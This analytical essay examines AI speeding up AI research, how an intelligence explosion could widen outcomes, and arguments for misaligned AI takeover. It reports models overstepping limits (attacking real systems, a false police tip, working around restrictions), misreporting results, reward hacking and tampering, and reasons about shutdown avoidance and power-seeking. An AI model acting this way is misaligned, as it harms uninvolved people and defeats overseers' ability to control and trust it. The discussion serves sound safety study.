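When Thorstad wrote, there was little direct evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research. METR has since studied this inside Anthropic, a leading developer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

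METR's public report mainly measures progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

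Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The redactions matter most for bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts against Thorstad in the short run. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the analysis behind that finding was also redacted.

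The speed-up in the researchers' own work must be much larger than twofold, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better algorithms, so if training compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speed-up, or about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, which brings her estimate to roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

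Cotra's estimate is very uncertain, as she says, and it can support either side. It suggests that AI already helps researchers enormously, and that progress could soon become much faster if the gains compound. But it also implies that ten times the labour has only doubled the pace, which is the kind of diminishing return Thorstad described.

One would expect the pace to double early in an intelligence explosion, but also if AI gave research a single large boost that then levelled off. Distinguishing between the two would require knowing whether the pace keeps rising as the models improve and whether the generation time keeps falling. METR's public figures compare only two periods and include no generation times. Ord thinks governments might require companies to report generation times.

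Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has "dramatically accelerated". According to Cotra, Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of an August 2026 report, the company said that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

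In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already met it. The filing is evidence that a company with full access to its own data thinks AI may soon double the pace of its research. A lasting doubling would meet the threshold even if research accelerated no further, so meeting it would not amount to an intelligence explosion.

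### Time horizons and tests of invention

METR's other evidence comes from publicly available models. METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

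Thorstad wrote in 2024 that nobody had offered a plausible measure of AI performance that showed consistent exponential growth. The time horizon is a good candidate. But a constant doubling time means exponential growth, with r equal to 1, so this trend alone is not evidence that progress feeds on itself. Ord compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails. Even an infinite time horizon would mean only that AI never failed at the kinds of task in the test. It might still be unable to learn continually or to think of anything new.

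Most of the measured progress is in work where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can train models on such problems by trial and error, which is much harder when success is vague or takes months to become clear. METR's November update included some of these harder cases. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

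Choosing a research direction and recognising a good result are tasks of this kind, and AI would have to do both to run the whole loop without people. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a direct test by Epoch AI. Researchers asked models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Neither had seen the paper, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are little evidence that they could invent one.

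An earlier experiment had a similar outcome. Researchers at Princeton and the UK's AI Security Institute gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that the agents ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how often to seek reviews of their work.

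These tests are small, one with a single target method and the other with two papers, and models have improved since. But they are good evidence that, in the second half of 2026, some of the best models could not do open-ended research alone. They don't contradict METR's finding, because AI can make a laboratory much faster while people still choose the direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research staff already log 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every eight hours of human work. It also warns that tasks that are hard to automate could hold back progress as they take up more of the researchers' time. If even a tenth of the original work still needs human judgement, and people do it no faster than before, research can become at most ten times as fast. To go beyond that, AI would have to get better at the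 open-ended work on which it did worst in these tests.

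## Why an intelligence explosion would widen the range of outcomes

If AI made research much faster, humanity could reach the same outcomes sooner, without those outcomes becoming more extreme. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that speeding up every historical process equally would not change the course of history. The argument for a wider range of outcomes therefore depends on what would fail to keep up: a developer's rivals, human decision-making, protection against new weapons, and learning from mistakes.

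### How a three-month lead grows

If two AI developers follow the same growth curve three months apart, and capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.19 times as capable as the follower. The ratio stays constant because both grow by the same percentage each month.

If capability grows towards a vertical asymptote, the ratio rises. When dA/dt = kA^r and r is above 1, and the leader has m months left before its asymptote, the follower has m + 3 months left, and the ratio between them is

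$$\frac{A_{\text{leader}}}{A_{\text{follower}}} = \left(\frac{m+3}{m}\right)^{1/(r-1)}$$

With r = 2, the exponent is 1, so the leader is 15/12 = 1.25 times as capable with twelve months left and 4 times as capable with one month left.

| Growth | 12 months left | 6 months left | 3 months left | 1 month left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling yearly (no asymptote) | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
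| r = 3 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.41 | 2 |
| r = 2 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| r = 1.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 4 | 16 |

Ord thinks that self-improving AI would make a winner-take-all contest more likely, because it would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. If a follower stays three months behind while progress speeds up, more progress fits into those three months, so the lead can grow even without an asymptote. Even a tenfold speed-up would make a three-month lead equal to two and a half years of progress at the old pace. If rounds of improvement cannot get shorter than some minimum, as Ord expects, growth might speed up from one doubling a year to one a month and stay there. The leader's level would then rise from 1.19 times the follower's to 8 times, and the ratio would stop rising. Once the leader reached a ceiling, the follower would catch up three months later, unless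 its own ceiling was lower.

In practice, followers do not have to repeat the leader's work. A developer that stole the leader's newest model every month would never fall more than a month behind, and with r = 2 and one month left, the ratio would be 2 instead of 4. The developer would still need enough chips to run the stolen models. Ideas also spread without theft. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that rival states can match the most advanced AI within months. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones.

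A gap of a few months is small at today's pace, but the same gap produces a ratio of 4 or 8 in the calculation above. If AI made invention ten times faster and followers still needed three months to catch up, their disadvantage would grow. It would stay about the same if AI also helped them copy ten times faster.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

Some politicians expect AI to provide a decisive advantage, one large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. Sinha reports in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026) that US President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Narayanan disagrees in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference. He argues that reaching any capability milestone first will not secure the economic rewards for a country, because those depend on slow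 work outside the laboratory.

A lead in AI capability falls far short of military dominance. In the previous section's labour model, a capability ratio of 4 means that the leader's AI does four times as much research work on the same chips. A follower with four times as many chips would match it. With equal chips, the leader would progress only twice as fast if research output rises only with the square root of effort.

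Factories then have to build the new weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI and robots to cause an "industrial explosion", in which machines build more machines without needing human labour. Based on how fast manufacturers can now build factories and robots, they think output could double every few years or even every few months. If it doubled yearly, a three-month head start would give the leader 19% more industry, which would be unlikely to decide a war. They add that biological growth shows that doubling in days or weeks is possible. If output doubled every two weeks, the same head start would give the leader about 90 times as much industry. But people would have to help build the first capable robots, so industrial growth would start slowly, and a lead of a few months might end before growth became fast.

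Nuclear weapons are another obstacle, because a state that can still retaliate after an attack can deter an enemy with greater industry or intelligence. The leading power would need a way around this, such as an effective missile defence, and MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even the prospect of one could be dangerous. A state that expected to lose its deterrent might attack while it still had one. The leading power might also start a war to keep a rival from overtaking it. A lead can therefore raise the chance of catastrophe even if it never becomes decisive, as long as enough governments believe it will.

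AI could give its owner an advantage without factories or war, by finding weaknesses in a rival's computer systems or planning diplomacy better than any human team. A company or country could also use a temporary lead to claim resources that nobody yet controls. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which increased its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and remains powerful largely because of that land. The equivalent today would be claiming resources in space. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so whoever first built industry elsewhere in the solar system could eventually outgrow everyone on Earth without attacking them.

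A three-month lead seems unlikely to be decisive on its own, because most of these routes take longer than that. It could become decisive if the leader used it to gain a lasting advantage, for instance by disabling its rival's AI programme. A lead of years could also be decisive.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade, or nearly double every year. In their cautious scenario, training runs have stopped growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort. Over ten years, it grows ten-million-fold, enough for more than 300 years of progress at current rates. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the required growth to 10,000-fold, which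 the scenario still exceeds.

This allowance assumes that more thinking can make up for physical bottlenecks. Sometimes it cannot, as in a drug trial of fixed length. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could offset slow ones elsewhere. That seems right, but a century's worth of progress achieved this way would look different from the last century's, and might include a great deal of software and theory but few new medicines.

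To show what such speed would mean, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and people walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis takes 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who opposed firing a nuclear torpedo during the crisis, has less than an hour to persuade his captain. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that he believed the United States would have taken a quite different and much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours.

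People in such a world would not think ten times faster. In a second version of the thought experiment, technology develops at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Elections, court cases and treaty negotiations would also fall behind, since many institutions work to fixed schedules.

The best reply to this argument is that AI could do much of the thinking. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy's advisers spent much of the thirteen days working out what the Soviet Union wanted and what each option would lead to. A superintelligent adviser might do that in minutes. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that such advice could help greatly, but leaders would still have to understand it, trust it and agree with one another. They could escape the time pressure by letting AI decide, but the outcome would then depend on whether the AI was trustworthy.

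Time pressure makes serious mistakes more likely but does not obviously make an extremely good outcome more likely, so on its own it widens the range mainly towards the bad end. Any widening towards the good end has to come from the technologies themselves, such as treatments that greatly extend healthy life.

### Weapons and defences

A century of inventions would include new ways to kill people. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention engineered pathogens that spread fast, resist treatment and kill nearly everyone they infect. They also describe drones the size of insects, so small that one for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. The destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s, and with a much larger industrial base, countries could expand their nuclear arsenals again. The same decade could also bring better protection,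 such as indoor ultraviolet lighting that kills germs, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems that detect new pathogens early.

If weapons and defences were both invented ten times sooner, the dangerous period between them might not shrink to a tenth of its length, because people have to build and install a defence before it protects anyone, whereas an attacker may need only one working weapon. The table uses hypothetical dates and assumes that a defence always takes five years to install after its invention, even when research runs ten times faster.

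| Case | Weapon ready | Defence invented | Defence installed | Time without protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon invented first, ordinary pace | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 35 | 15 years |
| Weapon invented first, research ten times faster | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 8 | 6 years |
| Defence invented first, ordinary pace | Year 30 | Year 20 | Year 25 | none |
| Defence invented first, research ten times faster | Year 3 | Year 2 | Year 7 | 4 years |

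Faster research shortens the period of danger when a weapon would have arrived before the defence against it anyway. But it creates a new danger when the defence would otherwise have been ready in time. Which effect is larger depends on how many technologies of each kind there are, which nobody knows.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that the yearly risk of global catastrophe would be significantly higher for many years. A higher yearly risk does not necessarily mean a higher total risk, since a risk ten times as high for a tenth as long would give about the same total. Their conclusion also depends on protection lagging behind, and the five-year installation time in the table is the kind of lag that would raise the total risk.

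Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful, mainly because of evidence from computer security. Programs that find software flaws faster than any human have been freely available for years, and they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better and can test them before an attack. In biology, an attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and learn skills that can't be picked up from text. Governments can add safeguards at each of these steps now, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. But Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can use a new technology while organisations are still slowly adopting it, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They recommend heavy investment in resilience, which they say the US government has so far been bad at providing. Their hope therefore depends on governments starting early, and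 an explosion would make an early start both more urgent and harder.

### Less room for trial and error

Societies usually learn to manage a technology after it has harmed them. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage and fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The industry responded with better testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. It could do so because the early attacks were survivable and it had years to respond.

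An explosion could remove both conditions. Ord argues that bigger jumps between successive AI models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. The first system to cause serious trouble might already be too capable for anyone to correct.

As a simple model, suppose that half of all worlds start out managing some crucial technology badly, and that each round of experience fixes half of the remaining failures. After five rounds, fewer than 2% of worlds still manage it badly. With time for only one round, 25% do. If success is worth 100 and failure 0, losing four rounds raises the standard deviation from about 12 to 43 and lowers the average from 98 to 75. The range widens because failure becomes more common, while the best outcome is no better.

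However, learning could also speed up. AI could run thousands of simulated trials in a day, and developers could test a model thoroughly before releasing it. This would work well for failures that a test can reproduce, but less well for the reactions of whole societies, which nobody knows how to simulate reliably, and for AI that behaves differently when it detects a test.

Policy could also restore some of the lost rounds. Ord's list of possible restrictions includes a limit on monthly gains in capability and compulsory pauses at certain levels. MacAskill and Moorhouse add the option of speeding up work on algorithms now, which would leave fewer easy improvements for when AI takes over the research and so spread the explosion over a longer period. In the short run this conflicts with Ord's restrictions, and it would also bring the start of the explosion forward, leaving less time to prepare.

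### How AI could narrow the range

AI could make the future either more or less predictable. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI systems that forecast better than the best humans, check political claims as people make them and help rivals negotiate. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. But these systems help only if people use them and take their advice. Governments often bar officials in sensitive jobs from using the best AI, and politicians already choose many advisers for loyalty even when impartial experts are available.

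Wealth might also help, because richer societies tend to spend more on safety and fight fewer wars. People with comfortable lives have more to lose from a disaster and less to gain from extra income, so they should be willing to give up a larger share of their wealth to avoid a disaster. But wealth would reduce the danger only if it arrived and spread before the worst weapons did.

Great wealth would also make sharing power more attractive. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of winning a race whose winner takes everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it should prefer a guaranteed 20% share, because a fifth of an enormous fortune already buys nearly everything anyone wants. Both options give the country 20% on average, but the standard deviation is 40 percentage points for the race and zero for the deal. Such a treaty would directly narrow the range of outcomes. The countries would have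 to sign it before the race was decided, since the winner would have no reason to sign afterwards, and they would need a way to make the winner keep its promise.

Power might also stay dispersed without a treaty, because ideas leak and several developers remain close in capability. The future would then depend less on any one ruler's wishes. But more people could obtain dangerous technology, and each developer would have a reason to take less care over safety before its competitors do. Dispersion would make permanent rule by a single group less likely, but it would make another extreme outcome, a catastrophic war or accident, harder to prevent.

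### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the world would change quickly enough for most of this to matter. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool whose effects depend on how people adopt it, and they think people should stop thinking of it as something like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is minor.

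Narayanan explained the reasoning in his July 2026 keynote. An invention affects the economy in four stages: researchers improve the underlying methods, companies turn them into products, early users try the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. The last stage takes decades. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. They took about 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever it was needed, so they could rearrange whole factories around the assembly line.

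He sees the same pattern with AI. His team measured how consistently AI agents perform and found that reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy rose dramatically. Translation software nearly matched humans almost a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable.

Narayanan says that this framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improving AI. An intelligence explosion would be such a discontinuity, so the framework might not apply to it. But he also argues that even success in the laboratory would not spread quickly. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three predictions that are often made together: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the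 world shortly afterwards. Narayanan denies that any of these follows from the one before. For example, a new medical treatment may need ten to fifteen years of trials with thousands of patients, and nobody can forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, because it is chaotic.

These are strong reasons to doubt that an explosion would quickly transform medicine or office work, but weaker reasons to doubt the dangers described above. Electricity took 40 years mostly because human managers had to learn to use it, and AI that could redesign a factory and run its robots would not need to wait for them. Narayanan replies that people can refuse to hand over that much control. He considers a world in which AI owns and runs companies dystopian even if the AI has the right goals. A country could refuse, but it might then fall behind one that did not.

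Kapoor and Narayanan's own distinction between adoption and attack poses a larger problem for the normal-technology view. If hospitals and governments take decades to adopt AI while attackers can use it at once, slow adoption leaves them unprotected for longer. The view is therefore a stronger argument against sudden prosperity than against sudden catastrophe. It is also an argument against a decisive economic lead, because a country cannot gain one from technology that its own industry has not yet adopted.

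### What kind of extremity would follow

A growing lead is mainly a reason to expect the future to be settled sooner, and only if the lead becomes decisive and its holder can make the result last. In that case, the range of possible outcomes would also widen, because more would depend on what the holder wanted.

A century of progress in a decade is a direct reason to expect that the world would soon be very different from today's. The resulting time pressure would also widen the range of outcomes, mostly by adding bad ones. New weapons and defences would do more than time pressure to widen the range in both directions, because the order in which they arrive could cause a catastrophe or prevent one. Losing the chance to learn by trial and error would also add mostly bad outcomes, and if the first serious mistake were irreversible, it would determine the future sooner.

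None of this shows that the value of the future would fall into two clusters, because whatever became permanent could still be mediocre.

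## How misaligned AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity

A lead gained in an intelligence explosion helps a developer only if its AI does what the developer wants. If the AI has other goals, the advantage belongs to the AI, and the people who built it could lose control of the future along with everyone else. The case for taking this danger seriously has five premises:

1. Developers will build highly capable AI systems that pursue goals.
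2. Some of these systems will have goals that their makers did not intend.
3. Most such goals give a system a reason to acquire resources and to keep itself running.
4. If such systems came into conflict with humanity, they could win.
5. The result would be lasting.

None of the premises mentions anyone dying. They lead to an AI takeover, and annihilation needs a further argument.

### Three versions of the argument

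Bostrom supplied the two best-known ideas behind the premises. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence has no intrinsic connection to what it ultimately wants, so a brilliant machine could care only about making paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis, from his paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that certain intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, an agent that wants paperclips has reason to protect itself and its goal, because it can't make any if someone switches it off and will make fewer if someone changes its goal. Other commonly listed aims are gaining resources, information and greater intelligence.

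Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. He also argues that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use, that some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, and that this will scale up until humanity has lost all power, which will be an existential catastrophe. He makes each step conditional on the ones before it so that readers can assign a probability to each. Unlike Bostrom's example of a single machine that converts the solar system, Carlsmith's account also explains why people would use AI they had reason to distrust.

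Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), go further than either. They think it close to certain that everyone will die if developers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Much of their confidence comes from how developers make AI. As El Louadi and Ben Romdhane summarise the point in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), programmers could read the software they wrote by hand, but developers now grow models by training them on enormous quantities of text, and nobody fully understands the result. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane reply that opacity is not evidence of strategy or hostile intent. That is true, but opacity also prevents developers from simply looking inside a model to confirm that its goals are safe.

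A reliable method for giving AI the right goals and checking that it has them would remove Yudkowsky and Soares's main reason for certainty and make one of the steps in Carlsmith's argument unlikely. Bostrom's two theses would still hold, because they concern what intelligent agents could want and what would be useful to them, but we could no longer infer much from them about the AI that people actually build.

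### Unintended goals

The first premise has become easier to accept. A language model by itself is not much of an agent, as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) observes, but developers can build it into a system that makes plans, carries them out and adjusts to the results. Such systems are valuable because they can replace human labour. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) rejected the whole chain of argument partly because models lacked autonomous agency. That objection is much weaker now that AI agents carry out long software jobs by themselves. The paper also said that nobody had observed misalignment on a lethal scale, which remains true.

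But an AI can complete tasks without having lasting goals. An agent that books a flight and then stops has nothing to gain from being more powerful next year. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that its most capable model at the time, Claude Mythos Preview, had no dangerous coherent goals, although it would sometimes misbehave to complete a task.

Training can give an AI the wrong goal in at least two ways. First, developers may reward something that only approximates what they want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few tomatoes in need of water as possible, so it put a bucket over its head. Second, an agent may learn a goal that fits its training but fails elsewhere. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but when researchers moved it to a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

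Thorstad accepts that errors like these will happen and that some will go undetected, but he doubts they will be large enough to lead to human disempowerment. An AI that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. The argument requires an AI that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that values something else so much that it would accept disempowerment to get it. For example, an AI that counts human disempowerment as a loss of 100 will refuse to take over for a gain of 10 but might do it for a gain of 1,000. An intelligence explosion would make this second kind of error more dangerous because it would increase what an AI could gain by taking over.

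To show that language models are unlikely to make such errors, Thorstad uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would do this. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons, which an agent that knows only keys and chests could not have done.

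The conversation is good evidence that GPT-4o understood what people would want, but weaker evidence of how a model behaves when a harmful action would help it finish a task. Tests in 2026 found that a model can understand what people would want and still act against it.

### Evidence from tests and incidents

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s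 incident* (2026), the model tried to get malicious code into software maintained by someone uninvolved in the test, though the attempt caused no real-world harm.

Researchers at the institute then ran simulated copies of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. This weakens Thorstad's inference from the conversation with GPT-4o, because a model can give the right moral answer and still act against it. But Mythos 5 was trying to finish an exercise, and nothing in these findings suggests that it wanted power over anyone.

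How often this happens depends heavily on the setting. Nine runs in 43 is about 21%. Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that Anthropic's review of 141,006 hacking tests found three incidents, involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The model's instructions in those tests described a simulation without internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, found later, and a scan of about 481 million transcripts that found no others as severe. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the tasks and instructions differed. Hacking tests also reward persistence and unusual solutions, so neither rate is a guide to ordinary use.

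AI models have also misbehaved outside hacking tests, though less severely. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of action: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a fee or an access token, and getting round a limit on one of the model's own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier hacking incidents.

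In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. After reaching a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it sent the police a tip claiming that it had seen someone matching the suspect's description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no such description. The model's instructions prohibited some actions, such as creating accounts, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone for a purpose. It attributes most of the other behaviour to what it calls persistence, in which a model that cannot complete a task "works around a restriction instead of stopping", as quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

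These cases support a mild form of the second premise, since unintended behaviour survived training and the company took more than two months to notice the false tip. They don't show that the models had unintended final goals. Persistence is more relevant to the third premise, because a system that treats restrictions as obstacles to its task is behaving, on a small scale, as Bostrom predicted. But getting past a paywall to finish a statistics project is far less extreme than trying to control the world.

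Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that bears on how dangerous goals might arise. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to cause harm to get them. In simulations, it attacked outside computer systems, tampered with the way it received rewards, and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several public models misbehaved to the same degree in the hacking simulations.

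This is stronger evidence than a single incident because it compares the same model before and after the training. It also partly answers Thorstad, who writes that no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument requires, because cheating on ordinary tasks led to a willingness to do serious harm, at least in simulations. But the experiment also identified a cause that developers can address. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, ranging from opportunities to cheat to broken tasks. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the warnings. An intelligence explosion would put much more pressure on this kind of checking.

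### Whether most goals favour seeking power

Thorstad mainly argues against instrumental convergence. He argues that Bostrom's thesis confuses what would be useful to agents with what they will do. Power would help with many goals, but agents have several goals at once and may refuse to sacrifice some of them for power. For example, money would help Thorstad with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. An agent that does pursue power may want only a little, as most people do.

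The argument for AI takeover therefore needs a much stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue some goals so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power. He thinks nobody has established this.

The most developed attempt is a set of theorems that the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. Suppose one move leads to a region with more options than another move does. If you shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many arrangements will favour the region with more options as the region with fewer. The agent can never leave the shutdown state, so shutdown offers the fewest options, and most arrangements favour avoiding it. In a simplified case with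 ten final outcomes, one of them shutdown, an agent with random preferences would like shutdown best 10% of the time.

Thorstad raises three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorems. First, the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, which would explain why people could not stop an AI already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Second, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would also gather resources at others' expense. Third, an agent with more options might use them to help humanity.

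He also thinks designers could easily fix this by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. In the simplified case, if 90 such outcomes replaced shutdown, 90 of the 99 outcomes would be harmless, and about 91% of random agents would choose Dreamland. Defenders could reply that a sensible agent would see all sheep-counting as much the same. But then we could infer little from the number of states about what the agent will choose, and the original argument depended on that inference.

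Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little from shuffled rewards about how a real agent gets its values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Most ways of shuffling his values over helping, robbing, blackmailing and murdering her would make him a criminal, but this doesn't mean that he only narrowly avoided becoming one. Training and moral learning shape an AI's values too, so the share of trained AIs that favour power may be very different from the share of possible values that do. This is his most damaging objection because it applies to any argument that simply counts possible goals.

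Tarsney, replying to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, tries to defend what is true in the thesis. He defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes. He proves, for several precise versions of this definition, that an agent whose preferences are completely unknown will tend to choose more power. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility but, unlike Turner and colleagues, does not assume that it adds up rewards over time.

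He also proves that no measure of power can predict the choice in every case, because which option gives more power depends on what the agent wants. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the others is certain to get a good result from the first option, but has a 92% chance from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome has an 11% chance of getting it from the first option and a 25% chance from the second.

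This difficulty shrinks as power approaches absolute. Whatever its preferences, an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would be at least as well off as it would be in any other position. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most agents unless they already expect to do very well without it or seeking it has severe downsides.

A simple model shows how much this depends on the chance of success. Give an agent's best outcome the value 1 and its worst the value 0. If it cooperates with people, it expects s. If it tries to seize power, it gets its best outcome with probability p and its worst if it fails. It will try if

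$$p > s$$

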